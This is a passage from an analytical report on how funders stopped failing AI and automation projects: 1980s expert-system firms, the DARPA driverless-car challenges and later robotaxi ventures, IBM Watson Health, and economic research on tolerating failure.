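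MYCIN matched specialists in bacterial diseases when doctors used it as its developers intended. It made mistakes when someone asked about a case its developers had not considered, or when medical knowledge changed. A demonstration would not have revealed these mistakes.

McCarthy still thought MYCIN performed reasonably well if the doctor had common sense and understood its limits. An investor could have accepted his whole argument and still expected narrow expert systems to sell. But the argument was much harder to reconcile with a general shell that any company could fill with its own knowledge, or with forecasts of a market worth billions.

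Symbolics went public in November 1984. In February 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, published *Information technology R&D*. According to the National Research Council, the report welcomed expert systems as the first real commercial products of 25 years of AI research, but found "several serious weaknesses" that only "fundamental breakthroughs" could fix. Its chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* estimated that maintenance already took up 50 to 90% of what organizations spent on ordinary software. A system that had to keep up with changing expert knowledge was unlikely to be cheaper to maintain. Later that year Lisp Machines Inc. raised $18.1 million and IntelliCorp made its second share offering.

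The next warning came from Douglas Lenat, a founder of Teknowledge who had moved to a research consortium in Texas, where he was trying to give computers a large store of common-sense knowledge. Around the beginning of 1986, he and his co-authors wrote in *CYC* that the recent history of expert systems showed how badly brittleness and the labor of collecting knowledge held them back. Teknowledge went public in March 1986.

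These warnings may have had little effect because early investors could make money even if the technology failed in the long run, as long as other people wanted their shares at the public offering. Phillips thinks the companies went public on excitement about AI, since their revenue would not have justified it, and that companies that waited found the market had cooled. An early investor who planned to sell had little reason to pay for a long test of whether customers could maintain their rules.

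### Who explained the failure

Neither Phillips nor Graylin and colleagues cite a report by any of these companies explaining why its technical approach fell short. Companies with public shareholders had to publish their losses, but not an assessment of their methods. A company still trying to sell an expert-system shell also had a reason not to list the shell's faults.

Hayes-Roth's writings of 1992 and 1994 come closest. Phillips says Hayes-Roth became chairman and chief executive of the merged Teknowledge in 1993. If so, he wrote the 1994 piece while running what remained of the company.

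Other insiders gave their explanations later, in interviews and emails to students, and most of them talked about the business. Philip Cooper, who founded Palladian, told Phillips that the company had stayed with Lisp for too long. Palladian spent more than $20 million of venture money on systems that gave financial and manufacturing advice, and it probably never sold more than $3 million worth in a year. David Moon, a founder of Symbolics, recalled that its engineers had written much of their software "for its own sake".

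Phillips reaches similar conclusions. She mainly blames inexperienced managers, confusion between products and consulting, poor understanding of customers and excessive publicity. These lessons are more useful to someone starting a company than to a researcher who wants to know how many rules an expert system could hold before it became unmanageable, or what went wrong when it did. The companies and their customers were best placed to collect that information, but if they did, little of it seems to have become public.

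### What survived, and what the market stopped

Expert systems had practical value despite the collapse. American Express used Inference's software to build a system that helped staff decide whether to approve credit-card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months, and productivity savings alone gave the company a yearly return of 45 to 67% on its investment. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

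Some companies did well by building a narrower product. In 1986 a group left Lisp Machines Inc. to found Gensym, which made software for monitoring and controlling industrial processes. It went public ten years later and had yearly revenue of about $35 million by 1999, though its shares had lost three quarters of their value. Trilogy, founded in 1990 by Stanford students who had learned about AI from Feigenbaum and others, helped sales staff work out which combinations of products a customer could order. By 1999 it had more than 800 employees. (The National Research Council says that Trilogy went public, but Phillips says it was still private and that only a company it had spun off had done so.)

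Trilogy put much of the necessary knowledge into the software before selling it, used a common programming language from the start, and planned to provide consulting. It also had much faster and cheaper computers than the companies of the early 1980s. Its success supports the case for specialized expert systems, but it doesn't show that the earlier companies could have succeeded with better management.

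The hardware business would probably have failed even if expert systems had worked perfectly. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a general-purpose Sun Microsystems workstation started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough for most developers. Sun could spread its costs over many more customers, and ordinary chips were improving quickly. Symbolics was also running out of buyers. Newquist estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, and thought there might be even fewer experienced Lisp programmers.

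Revenue was a misleading measure of progress in AI. Symbolics' sales rose partly because of publicity and defense contracts, and fell largely because Sun offered a cheaper computer. An investor who judged the field by those sales would have been too optimistic in 1985 and might have been too pessimistic in 1988.

Investors did eventually stop paying. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt seven years after its founding, and Palladian closed about five years after Cooper raised his first money. DARPA took about as long to let its two expert-system contracts run out. This comparison is weak evidence about which kind of funder has better judgment, because Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had money from both, and each kind of funder could see what the other was doing.

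The companies' investors also made cuts that may have been mistakes. Graylin and colleagues report that investors forced Symbolics to delay a chip for cheaper machines and to cancel a project with Intel that would have let customers run finished Lisp programs on ordinary PCs. Both projects addressed the weakness that Sun exploited. The evidence comes largely from people at Symbolics, who had reason to blame the investors, and Sun might have won anyway. But the investors seem to have been reacting to missed deadlines and a shortage of cash, from which they could not have judged whether the projects were sound.

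By the early 1990s most financiers avoided anything called artificial intelligence, according to Phillips. Companies that still used the technology described themselves by what their software did, such as managing customer service or planning production. The new descriptions let some useful work continue, but they also made it harder to tell which methods had failed and which had merely become unfashionable.

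## Self-driving vehicles: a public prize, then private capital

Many of the people who built the self-driving industry first competed for a DARPA prize, then went to work for private investors. Their work shows how the same engineers fared under two very different kinds of funder.

Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a consensus that existing research programs could not deliver the necessary technology. Congress had also given DARPA the power to award cash prizes, and in 2003 the agency offered $1 million for the vehicle that drove itself across a desert course fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours.

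With a prize, unlike a contract, DARPA sets a task and pays only a team that completes it. The other teams and their sponsors cover their own costs and decide for themselves when to give up. The result of a race is also hard to dispute, because the public can see whether a vehicle finishes in time.

### The race that nobody finished

On March 13, 2004, fifteen self-driving vehicles competed for a $1 million DARPA prize on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and some never moved. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee built by Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, went farthest, at 7.4 miles, and DARPA did not award the prize.

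Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) describes the series of small failures that ended Sandstorm's run. The vehicle broke off its front fender and lost its sensors, leaving it only satellite positioning to steer by. It then veered off course and got stuck on a large rock. As it tried to free itself, rubber torn from its tires landed near the engine and caught fire.

The team published its own account within three months. In *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (2004), Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues list each of the day's incidents, including collisions with three fence posts and a boulder. They also describe a plan that failed before the race. The team wanted a perfect map of the whole region, about 50,000 square miles, and spent roughly 1,000 hours correcting road data by hand, but the result was still too patchy to trust. So the team waited until DARPA released the route, a few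 hours before the start, and had 14 people correct only that narrow strip. Another team could have used this account to avoid the same mistake, so it meets the standard for an honest negative result.

If a contract had called for 142 miles, a program manager would have had good grounds to drop a team that covered only 5% of that distance. DARPA had no contract to cancel. It recalls announcing a second race the next day (DARPA, 2014), and it later doubled the prize. Thirty-five of the earlier teams, including the Red Team, applied again.

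DARPA tried to present the 2004 result favorably. Its deputy program manager for the event called the performances "extremely impressive", and the agency's report to Congress quoted a magazine that had called the race "a resounding success". Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) argue more specifically, in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, that the best vehicles had sustained speeds nobody had demonstrated before. All of these people had an interest in the contest's reputation. But the distances the vehicles had covered were public, so readers could judge the result for themselves, which the public could rarely do with DARPA's earlier programs.

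### What changed by 2005 and 2007

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 55 miles in a mock town, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Teams that applied or registered | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
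| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 in time | 6, of which 3 or 4 in time |
| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, 7.4 miles | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon, just over 4 hours |

(Reports of the 2007 race disagree on whether the University of Pennsylvania's vehicle met the limit.)

DARPA (2006) told Congress that, for the second race, officials watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and invited 43 to a week of trials. Scores at each stage predicted race results quite well. DARPA revealed the exact route only two hours before a team's start, so teams couldn't tune their vehicles to it the way Martin Marietta's engineers had tuned theirs to their test track in the 1980s.

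Stanford's car, Stanley, combined readings from lasers, a camera and radar into a map of the ground it could safely drive on, and used the map to set its direction and speed. A separate group within the team, which had built none of the components, tested the car. Stanley won, and the Red Team's two vehicles came second and third. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

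The second contest cost DARPA only about $9.8 million, including the prize, because others paid for the vehicles. Teams could not charge their expenses to government contracts, and the prize would have come to only about $10,000 each if split among the 195 applicants. Stanford's main supporters were a Volkswagen laboratory, a venture capital firm, Android and Red Bull. A team with a good idea but no sponsor might never have reached the start, so it would not appear in DARPA's results.

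DARPA also required a technical paper from each team and published them all. Stanford's paper describes the team as a semifinalist, so the team wrote it before the race, and papers written then could not explain what went wrong on the day. Some losing teams explained their failures afterward. *CajunBot*, about a Louisiana vehicle that reached mile 17, explains why the vehicle failed to restart after a long pause.

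The 2007 contest, the Urban Challenge, mixed the two kinds of funding. DARPA (2006) offered selected teams up to $1 million each for development, in exchange for limited rights to the technology. Teams without this funding could also enter. The vehicles had to obey traffic laws, merge with moving cars and take their turn at intersections. Boss, the winner from Carnegie Mellon, averaged about 14 miles an hour, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*.

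Vehicles improved greatly between 2004 and 2007, but the prizes were only part of the reason. Teams had better sensors and faster computers than their predecessors in the 1980s, and the strongest universities had years of DARPA-funded research behind them. The prizes gave teams a deadline and a common test, and brought in people who had never worked for the Defense Department.

### From the races to the companies

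Larry Page, a founder of Google, watched the 2005 contest. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team, recalls in a sidebar to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), by Brachman, Gunning and Burke, that Page later persuaded him to start Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of the project's early staff had taken part in the contests. Thrun writes that self-driving cars "would not exist" without DARPA's leadership, but he won one of its contests and probably gives it too much credit.

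Contest veterans also joined or started competitors to Waymo. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Boss, co-founded Argo AI, and Chris Urmson, who had directed the Boss team, left Google and co-founded Aurora. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, accusing Anthony Levandowski, another contest veteran, of taking thousands of confidential files when he left. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. The 2005 teams had published their designs, but by then a design could be worth more than all the DARPA prizes combined.

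| | Uber's self-driving unit | Argo AI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Uber, Toyota, Denso, SoftBank | Ford, Volkswagen | General Motors, Honda, SoftBank |
| Money | Reportedly nearly $3 billion spent | About $3.6 billion promised, partly in kind | More than $10 billion spent by General Motors |
| Who stopped it | Uber, December 2020 | Ford and Volkswagen, October 2022 | General Motors, December 2024 |
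| Main reasons given | Cost, long wait | No new investors, long wait | Cost and time to expand, competition |
| Where the technology and staff went | Aurora | Largely Ford and Volkswagen | General Motors' driver-assistance work |

Uber's spending on self-driving cars and smaller projects, such as flying cars, rose from $230 million in 2016 to $457 million in 2018, according to the company's filing for its public share offering (Carrier Management, 2019). Uber's co-founder had once called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, but in the filing Uber expected to rely on human drivers for the foreseeable future, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). That same month, outside investors agreed to put $1 billion into the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. The SoftBank Vision Fund supplied a third of it, according to Debevoise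 & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona a year earlier. The Robot Report wrote that, shortly before the crash, an employee had reportedly complained in an email that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". The public learned of the complaint through leaks to the press. It is unclear how much the 2019 investors knew about how well the cars drove, but large investors can usually ask for that information.

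Investors soon lost patience. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020) reports that SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and others spent months privately urging Uber's chief executive to reconsider. The pandemic had also cut Uber's revenue. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, along with $400 million in cash. Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020) reports that, in return, Uber, the unit's employees and its investors would together own 40% of Aurora, which was valued at $10 billion. That stake was worth $4 billion on paper, or $3.6 billion after subtracting the cash, about half the unit's value twenty months earlier.

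Argo's owners gave similar reasons in 2022. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors, and that large-scale, profitable self-driving was still a long way off. It wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its spending to driver-assistance features it could sell sooner. General Motors did much the same with Cruise two years later, citing the time and money needed to expand a taxi service and growing competition.

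These decisions count only partly as early termination. The owners had learned that the work would take much longer than they had hoped, which is evidence about the approach, but a richer owner might have carried on despite it. The companies did share some useful research. Uber's scientists published papers on how a car can predict what other road users will do, and Argo released Argoverse, a collection of maps and sensor recordings that other researchers still use. But the closing announcements covered costs and strategy, not which parts of the driving problem the engineers had failed to solve.

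### Waymo, and what patience looked like from outside

Google's parent company, Alphabet, was Waymo's only funder until 2020, eleven years after the project began. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, by which time it operated in 15 US cities. The company reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before.

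This shows that patient funding can produce a working service, but not yet that the service makes money. Alphabet does not report Waymo's profits separately, but the division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Even after that loss, Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion that quarter. Few other owners could have been so patient, and Hong points out that Waymo now depends more on outside investors and lenders.

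By 2019, Uber's self-driving unit, Argo, Cruise and Waymo had all spent heavily for years and earned little. An outsider would have struggled to tell whether funders were being patient with a sound project or escalating their commitment to a failing one. Waymo offered one piece of hard evidence in October 2020, when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Uber gave up its unit two months later.

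Waymo's later success also raises the possibility that General Motors stopped a sound project. Driverless taxis were clearly possible by 2024, but Waymo had a long lead, and Cruise's version might never have become safe and affordable. After 2007 the leading teams never again ran on the same course under the same rules. A shared test might have shown the owners how far behind their systems were.

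### What regulators made the companies disclose

For years, the nearest substitute was a set of annual reports that companies testing on California's roads had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Each company reported how many miles it had driven and how many "disengagements" it had, meaning times a human driver took over because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

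The ranking was not very reliable. Companies used their own judgment about which takeovers to count, and one that tested in crowded streets would look worse than one that stayed in quiet suburbs. Caution could also make a company look worse, since a driver who took over early added to the count. A company could do its hardest testing in another state, and the requirement did not cover commercial services running without a driver. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, publicly attacked the measure in 2020. He had a commercial interest in the rankings, but these criticisms hold regardless.

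Crash investigations revealed much more. After the death in Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board, which had no financial stake in Uber, explained the technical failure more usefully than anything in the announcement of the unit's sale.

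Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The public data do not include miles driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate, and companies may ask the agency to withhold their descriptions of crashes. The system also depends on companies reporting truthfully, which Cruise soon failed to do.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first written report to federal regulators left out the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that employees had played video of the crash for officials, sometimes over a poor connection, without telling them about the dragging.

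California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These penalties totaled about 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on the company. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company halted its driverless cars nationwide, Vogt resigned within a month, and about a quarter of the staff soon lost their jobs. A regulator that can stop a company from operating has more power over it than one that can only impose fines of this size.

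California's utilities commission still collects figures that a company would be unlikely to publicize. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that in the third quarter of 2026 Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the state, up from 41.1% the quarter before. They stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. Waymo also reported 201 collisions, counting even minor contact, down from 291. The filings are good evidence of how the service is running but do not explain why the software needs help.

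### Why a race could not settle it today

The private phase was far larger than the public one. Uber's spending in 2018 alone was more than 45 times what DARPA spent on the 2005 contest, though DARPA's figure leaves out the sponsors' money. The companies also took on a much harder task, which more candid investors would not have made easy. The desert races had no moving obstacles, and the Urban Challenge took place on a closed course without pedestrians or traffic lights. A taxi service has to handle pedestrians and traffic lights every day, and its mistakes can kill someone.

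The difference in difficulty also limits what a public race can show. In 2004 every vehicle failed within eight miles, so one morning was enough to show that none of them worked. The five vehicles that finished in 2005 drove a combined 660 miles. Waymo reported about six collisions per million miles in California in 2026, and at that rate its cars would have roughly a 0.4% chance of a collision over 660 miles. A race of that length could still expose a very bad system, but it could not distinguish a safe system from one that crashed ten times as often.

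## IBM Watson Health and its sale to a private-equity firm

IBM left medical AI through a sale, whereas Ford and General Motors closed their driverless-taxi companies and kept the parts they could use. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm. By then it had run the business for more than six years, and the problems with its best-known product, which advised doctors on cancer treatment, were already public.

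IBM's Watson computer beat the champion Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The next day, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance and law. But *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reports that the scientist behind Watson urged caution inside the company.

IBM went ahead on a large scale. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news outlet STAT, quotes a sales representative who said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to treating cancer. The health division had 7,000 people, and IBM expected a market of $200 billion. It also bought several medical data and software firms, including Truven for $2.6 billion. Telecare Aware's *Who needs Watson Health?* puts the total cost of building the business at well over $4 billion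 and its revenue at about $1 billion, with no profit.

### How Watson learned to recommend treatments

IBM's cancer product, Watson for Oncology, got its recommendations from doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. It worked roughly like this:

1. The doctors and IBM's engineers made up patients with a particular cancer, varying details such as how far it had spread.
2. For each patient, the doctors marked treatments as recommended (green), possible (orange) or not recommended (red).
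3. Another hospital entered the details of a real patient, and Watson ranked the treatments according to the New York doctors' preferences.
4. Watson then searched published studies for evidence to show beside its recommendation.

Watson's recommendations did not come from the studies it cited, so the two could conflict. A surgeon in South Korea described asking Watson about a patient whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a drug he would normally use only if it had, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread.

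Watson also didn't learn from whether patients lived or died. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented patients by pointing out, fairly, that old records reflect outdated treatments. But specialists had to supply Watson's knowledge and keep it current, the same bottleneck that expert systems had in the 1980s. After nearly six years, Watson covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and that Watson could not change that fast.

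### The audit at MD Anderson

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM in 2012 to build a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor. The hospital wanted to give doctors elsewhere the advice its own specialists would give. TMC's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) introduced the project by comparing it to the first moon landing.

MD Anderson was both IBM's customer and the project's funder, and its parent university's auditors exposed the project's problems in a report published on January 31, 2017. According to the trade magazine CIO, the project had cost $62 million, with almost $40 million going to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval. The hospital had extended IBM's contract 12 times. It had also expanded the project from one kind of leukemia to six and then to lung cancer,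 though no doctor was using the system to treat patients and no other hospital had tried it. When the hospital changed its medical records software in 2016, nobody updated the system to work with it. IBM withdrew its support that September and agreed with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

The contracts listed results that IBM and PwC had to deliver, but the auditors found that the hospital paid whether or not it got them. Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, disputed this in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said her team had reviewed the work before paying, and that the work differed from the contract because the project was an experiment and its goals had changed. The university's chancellor accepted that goals shift in research, but wrote that poor records made it "impossible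 to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met".

Chin has a point that it makes little sense to hold an experiment to a target written 18 months earlier. But the hospital could have written down each new target and had somebody outside the team check it. Chin said senior technology staff came to the weekly meetings and could have objected, but her husband was the hospital's president, so objecting may not have been easy.

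The hospital had already suspended the project in late 2016, according to Fierce Biotech, so the audit did not stop it. The audit also did not explain what had gone wrong technically, because the auditors examined purchasing and left the science to a separate review by an outside consultant. In a statement to Engadget (2017), IBM stressed that the audit had not assessed the system's value, but it also cited a figure from the audit, 90% accuracy on lung cancer decisions, as a reason to be proud.

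Chin gave a more useful technical account in her interview with STAT. Watson had difficulty reading medical records full of abbreviations, errors and individual writing styles. The hospital also had too few patients to discover which treatments suited whom. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer is a small number, because dividing them by ten yes-or-no characteristics produces 1,024 groups of about ten people each.

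In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a scornful but detailed commentary on the audit, Dinsmore replies that the team knew from the start how many patients it had. He also points out that the team asked for another $14 million to expand the project after working with the records long enough to know how messy they were. That request looks like escalation of commitment. Dinsmore thinks a donor's $50 million pledge may have made the team less worried about its budget.

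### Agreement studies and leaked slides

IBM was selling Watson for Oncology in Asia, Europe and the United States without having run a clinical trial, which regulators did not require. Most of the public evidence came from agreement studies, in which a hospital counted how often Watson recommended the same treatment as the hospital's doctors. By September 2017 these had appeared only as conference abstracts. All but one of the studies of Watson for Oncology came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both.

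Watson's agreement with doctors ranged from about 33% at a hospital in Copenhagen to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. But agreement is an odd way to measure the value of advice. At 96% agreement, Watson could change the treatment of at most 4% of patients, and each of those cases would count against it even if its recommendation was right. The Danish figure doesn't prove that two thirds of the advice was bad, because doctors in different countries often treat the same cancer differently, and the Danish doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies.

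The Copenhagen hospital tested the system before committing its money, as staged funding is supposed to work, and did not buy it. MD Anderson might have saved a great deal by doing something similar. But the Copenhagen hospital did not publish its study, and other hospitals learned of the result from reporters.

The most damaging evidence came from inside IBM. In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and the health division's deputy chief, presented two sets of slides that circulated widely among the division's managers. The press obtained parts of them a year later, as STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes.

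Norden reported that one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using between 106 invented patients (for ovarian cancer) and 635 (for lung cancer). Nobody had consulted a statistician about how many they needed. In one example, Watson recommended a treatment that included bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case came from testing and did not involve a real patient, and the slides do not mention any patient being harmed. A doctor at a Florida hospital that helped promote Watson had told IBM, "We bought it for marketing".

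Norden also wrote that the agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He thought Watson in its current form was unlikely to improve care or save money, and that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best and have serious adverse business consequences at worst". IBM had started selling Watson before testing it, so a good result would have added little to its sales, while a bad one could have ended them.

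Norden publicly compared demanding a trial of Watson to demanding a trial of parachutes. In April 2018, nine months after the second set of slides, another executive, a senior vice president, said the product was "going fabulously". IBM told STAT that 230 hospitals used the product and that the company had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national treatment guidelines.

IBM's managers had a frank negative report and kept selling the product. The slides were addressed to the people who could cut the funding, but hospitals deciding whether to trust Watson's advice saw them only after a leak.

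### What Francisco Partners bought

IBM itself stopped developing and selling another product, Watson for Drug Discovery, because of poor financial results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM stops development, sales of Watson for Drug Discovery*. In late 2021 it hired a bank to find a buyer for the health business, and several private-equity firms made bids, according to Axios reporting cited in AuntMinnie's *IBM again considering sale of Watson Health*.

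The announcement by Francisco Partners (2022) lists what it bought:

- MarketScan, a family of databases of patient records
- Micromedex, which helps doctors make treatment decisions
- medical imaging software
- software for managing clinical trials
- Health Insights, a set of tools for analyzing health data
- software for government social programs

KFF Health News' *Worries Over Privacy In Sale Of IBM’s Health Database MarketScan* reports that MarketScan held the records of 270 million Americans, and that its founder was alarmed about their privacy. According to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, IBM kept Watson's core AI technology.

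The new owner renamed the business Merative and organized it into six product families. Watson for Oncology is neither among them nor in the list of purchased assets. In Francisco Partners' launch announcement, Merative's management promised to "invest heavily in expanding the reach of these products". In September 2025, Merative's Truven division acquired Springbuk, which helps employers analyze their health costs, according to Holland & Knight (2025), the law firm that advised Springbuk.

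IBM and the buyer did not disclose the price. Bloomberg reported that it was more than $1 billion, which would be roughly a quarter of what IBM had spent. In its announcement, IBM described the sale as a step toward focusing on cloud computing and AI. It did not say what had gone wrong with Watson's cancer advice, so anyone who wanted to learn from the failure still had to rely on the audit, the leaked slides and the press.

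The sale gives almost no evidence about how a private-equity owner would treat AI research, because Francisco Partners bought data and software that already had customers, rather than the research. IBM had paid for the work on cancer advice and bore the loss on it.

### What happens to research after a buyout

Private equity has financed very little AI research, so there are few better cases to examine than Watson Health. Its recent AI deals mostly involve established products. In November 2026, GrowthCurve Capital took a majority stake in TailorMed, whose software helps patients afford medication and reaches more than 950 hospitals (Pennic, *TailorMed Secures Majority Private Equity Investment*, 2026). A month earlier, Altaris bought a business that sells AI-enabled data tools to drug companies (PE Hub, *Altaris completes carve-out of Clarivate's life sciences and healthcare business*, 2026).

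There is better evidence on other kinds of research. In a typical buyout, the fund borrows much of the purchase price, and critics fear that the company will cut research to pay the interest. Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg tested this using patents in *Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (2010). They started with about 11,000 deals completed by 2005 and kept the 472 companies that successfully applied for at least one US patent between three years before the deal and five years after. These companies had 6,398 patents. The disk-drive maker Seagate had another 2,540, enough to distort the averages, so the economists studied it separately.

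They estimated a patent's importance by counting the later patents that cited it in the calendar year it was granted and the next three. Patents that companies applied for by the end of the buyout year averaged 1.99 citations. Those applied for later averaged 2.49, or 25% more.

Citation rates vary between fields and over time, so the economists also scored each patent by subtracting the average citations of patents of the same type and year. A patent with five citations scores one if similar patents average four. Before the buyouts the average score was close to zero. Afterward it was between 0.76 and 1.14, depending on how they classified patents from the year of the deal.

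The number of patents did not appear to change, but companies concentrated them in fewer areas. Patent quality rose most in the fields where companies had already been strong or were expanding. Lerner and colleagues found no sign that companies had given up fundamental research for quick commercial results, as far as patents can show.

The funds may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway. Lerner and colleagues could not rule this out, but they think it explains little of the improvement, because most of the companies were in traditional industries where patents mattered less to a buyer, and because the improvement came mainly two or three years after the deal. When they compared each company's patents only with its own earlier ones, the improvement was smaller.

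These results reasonably answer the claim that buyouts always ruin research. They are much weaker evidence about AI laboratories, which depend heavily on unpatented software and data, and the sample ends long before the current AI industry existed. The economists also had to exclude divisions sold by larger companies, as Watson Health was, from their patent counts because the parent company often holds the division's patents.

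Researchers can also learn little from patents about the projects a new owner stops. A company will end up with patents in fewer fields whether it drops a hopeless line of research or a promising one, and a failed project usually doesn't produce a patent that explains the failure. Economists have observed stopping decisions more directly among venture investors.

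## What studies of funders have measured about stopping failing projects

Economists have studied how venture firms, drug companies and a US energy agency decide to stop projects. None of these studies is about AI, but most cover hundreds or thousands of decisions, whereas only a handful are well documented in the history of AI. The findings seem to conflict. Several studies suggest that people fund failing projects for too long, while another finds that scientists do better work for a funder that tolerates failure.

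### Why a funder might tolerate failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso used a mathematical model to argue for tolerating failure. A researcher works for two periods and in each uses either a known method or an untried one. The untried method is less likely to succeed the first time, but if it does, the researcher learns that it is better than the known one and can use it again. The funder sees successes and failures but not which method the researcher chose, so it can influence the choice only through pay and job security.

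As an invented example, suppose the known method succeeds half the time. There is a 35% chance that the untried method always works; otherwise, it never does. A researcher who tries it and fails goes back to the known method. The table gives the researcher's average number of rewarded successes.

| The funder's rule | Known method in both periods | Untried method first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward every success, keep the researcher after a failure | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025 |
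| Reward every success, dismiss the researcher after an early failure | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |
| Reward only a late success, keep the researcher after a failure | 0.50 | 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 |

The funder gets slightly more successes if the researcher tries the new method first (1.025 against 1). But if an early failure means dismissal, the researcher does better by sticking to the known method. When the funder rewards only late successes, an early failure doesn't reduce the researcher's reward, and whatever the researcher learns from it helps them succeed later.

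Manso's full model also allows for researchers who make no effort, and rewarding late success motivates them to work. He concludes that a funder who wants new methods should tolerate or sometimes reward early failure, and pay well for long-run success. A funder who wants a known method applied diligently should pay for each success and dismiss people who fail.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) then looked for this effect among life scientists. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity that supports scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist who fails a review gets reduced support for about two more years. An NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a particular project, and a scientist with poor results will struggle to renew it.

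The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on funders such as NIH. The economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less, allowing for the papers' age, than their least-cited earlier paper.

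Tolerance probably doesn't explain all of this. The institute chooses people it expects to do brilliant work, and its panels may notice promise that a publication record doesn't show. An appointment also brings generous funding, and prestige that could attract citations by itself. Still, an increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if the scientists were taking more risks.

### An energy agency that rated its projects every quarter

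The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US funding agency, has unusually detailed records of its decisions. Congress modeled it on DARPA and first funded it in 2009. Its program managers usually serve for three years.

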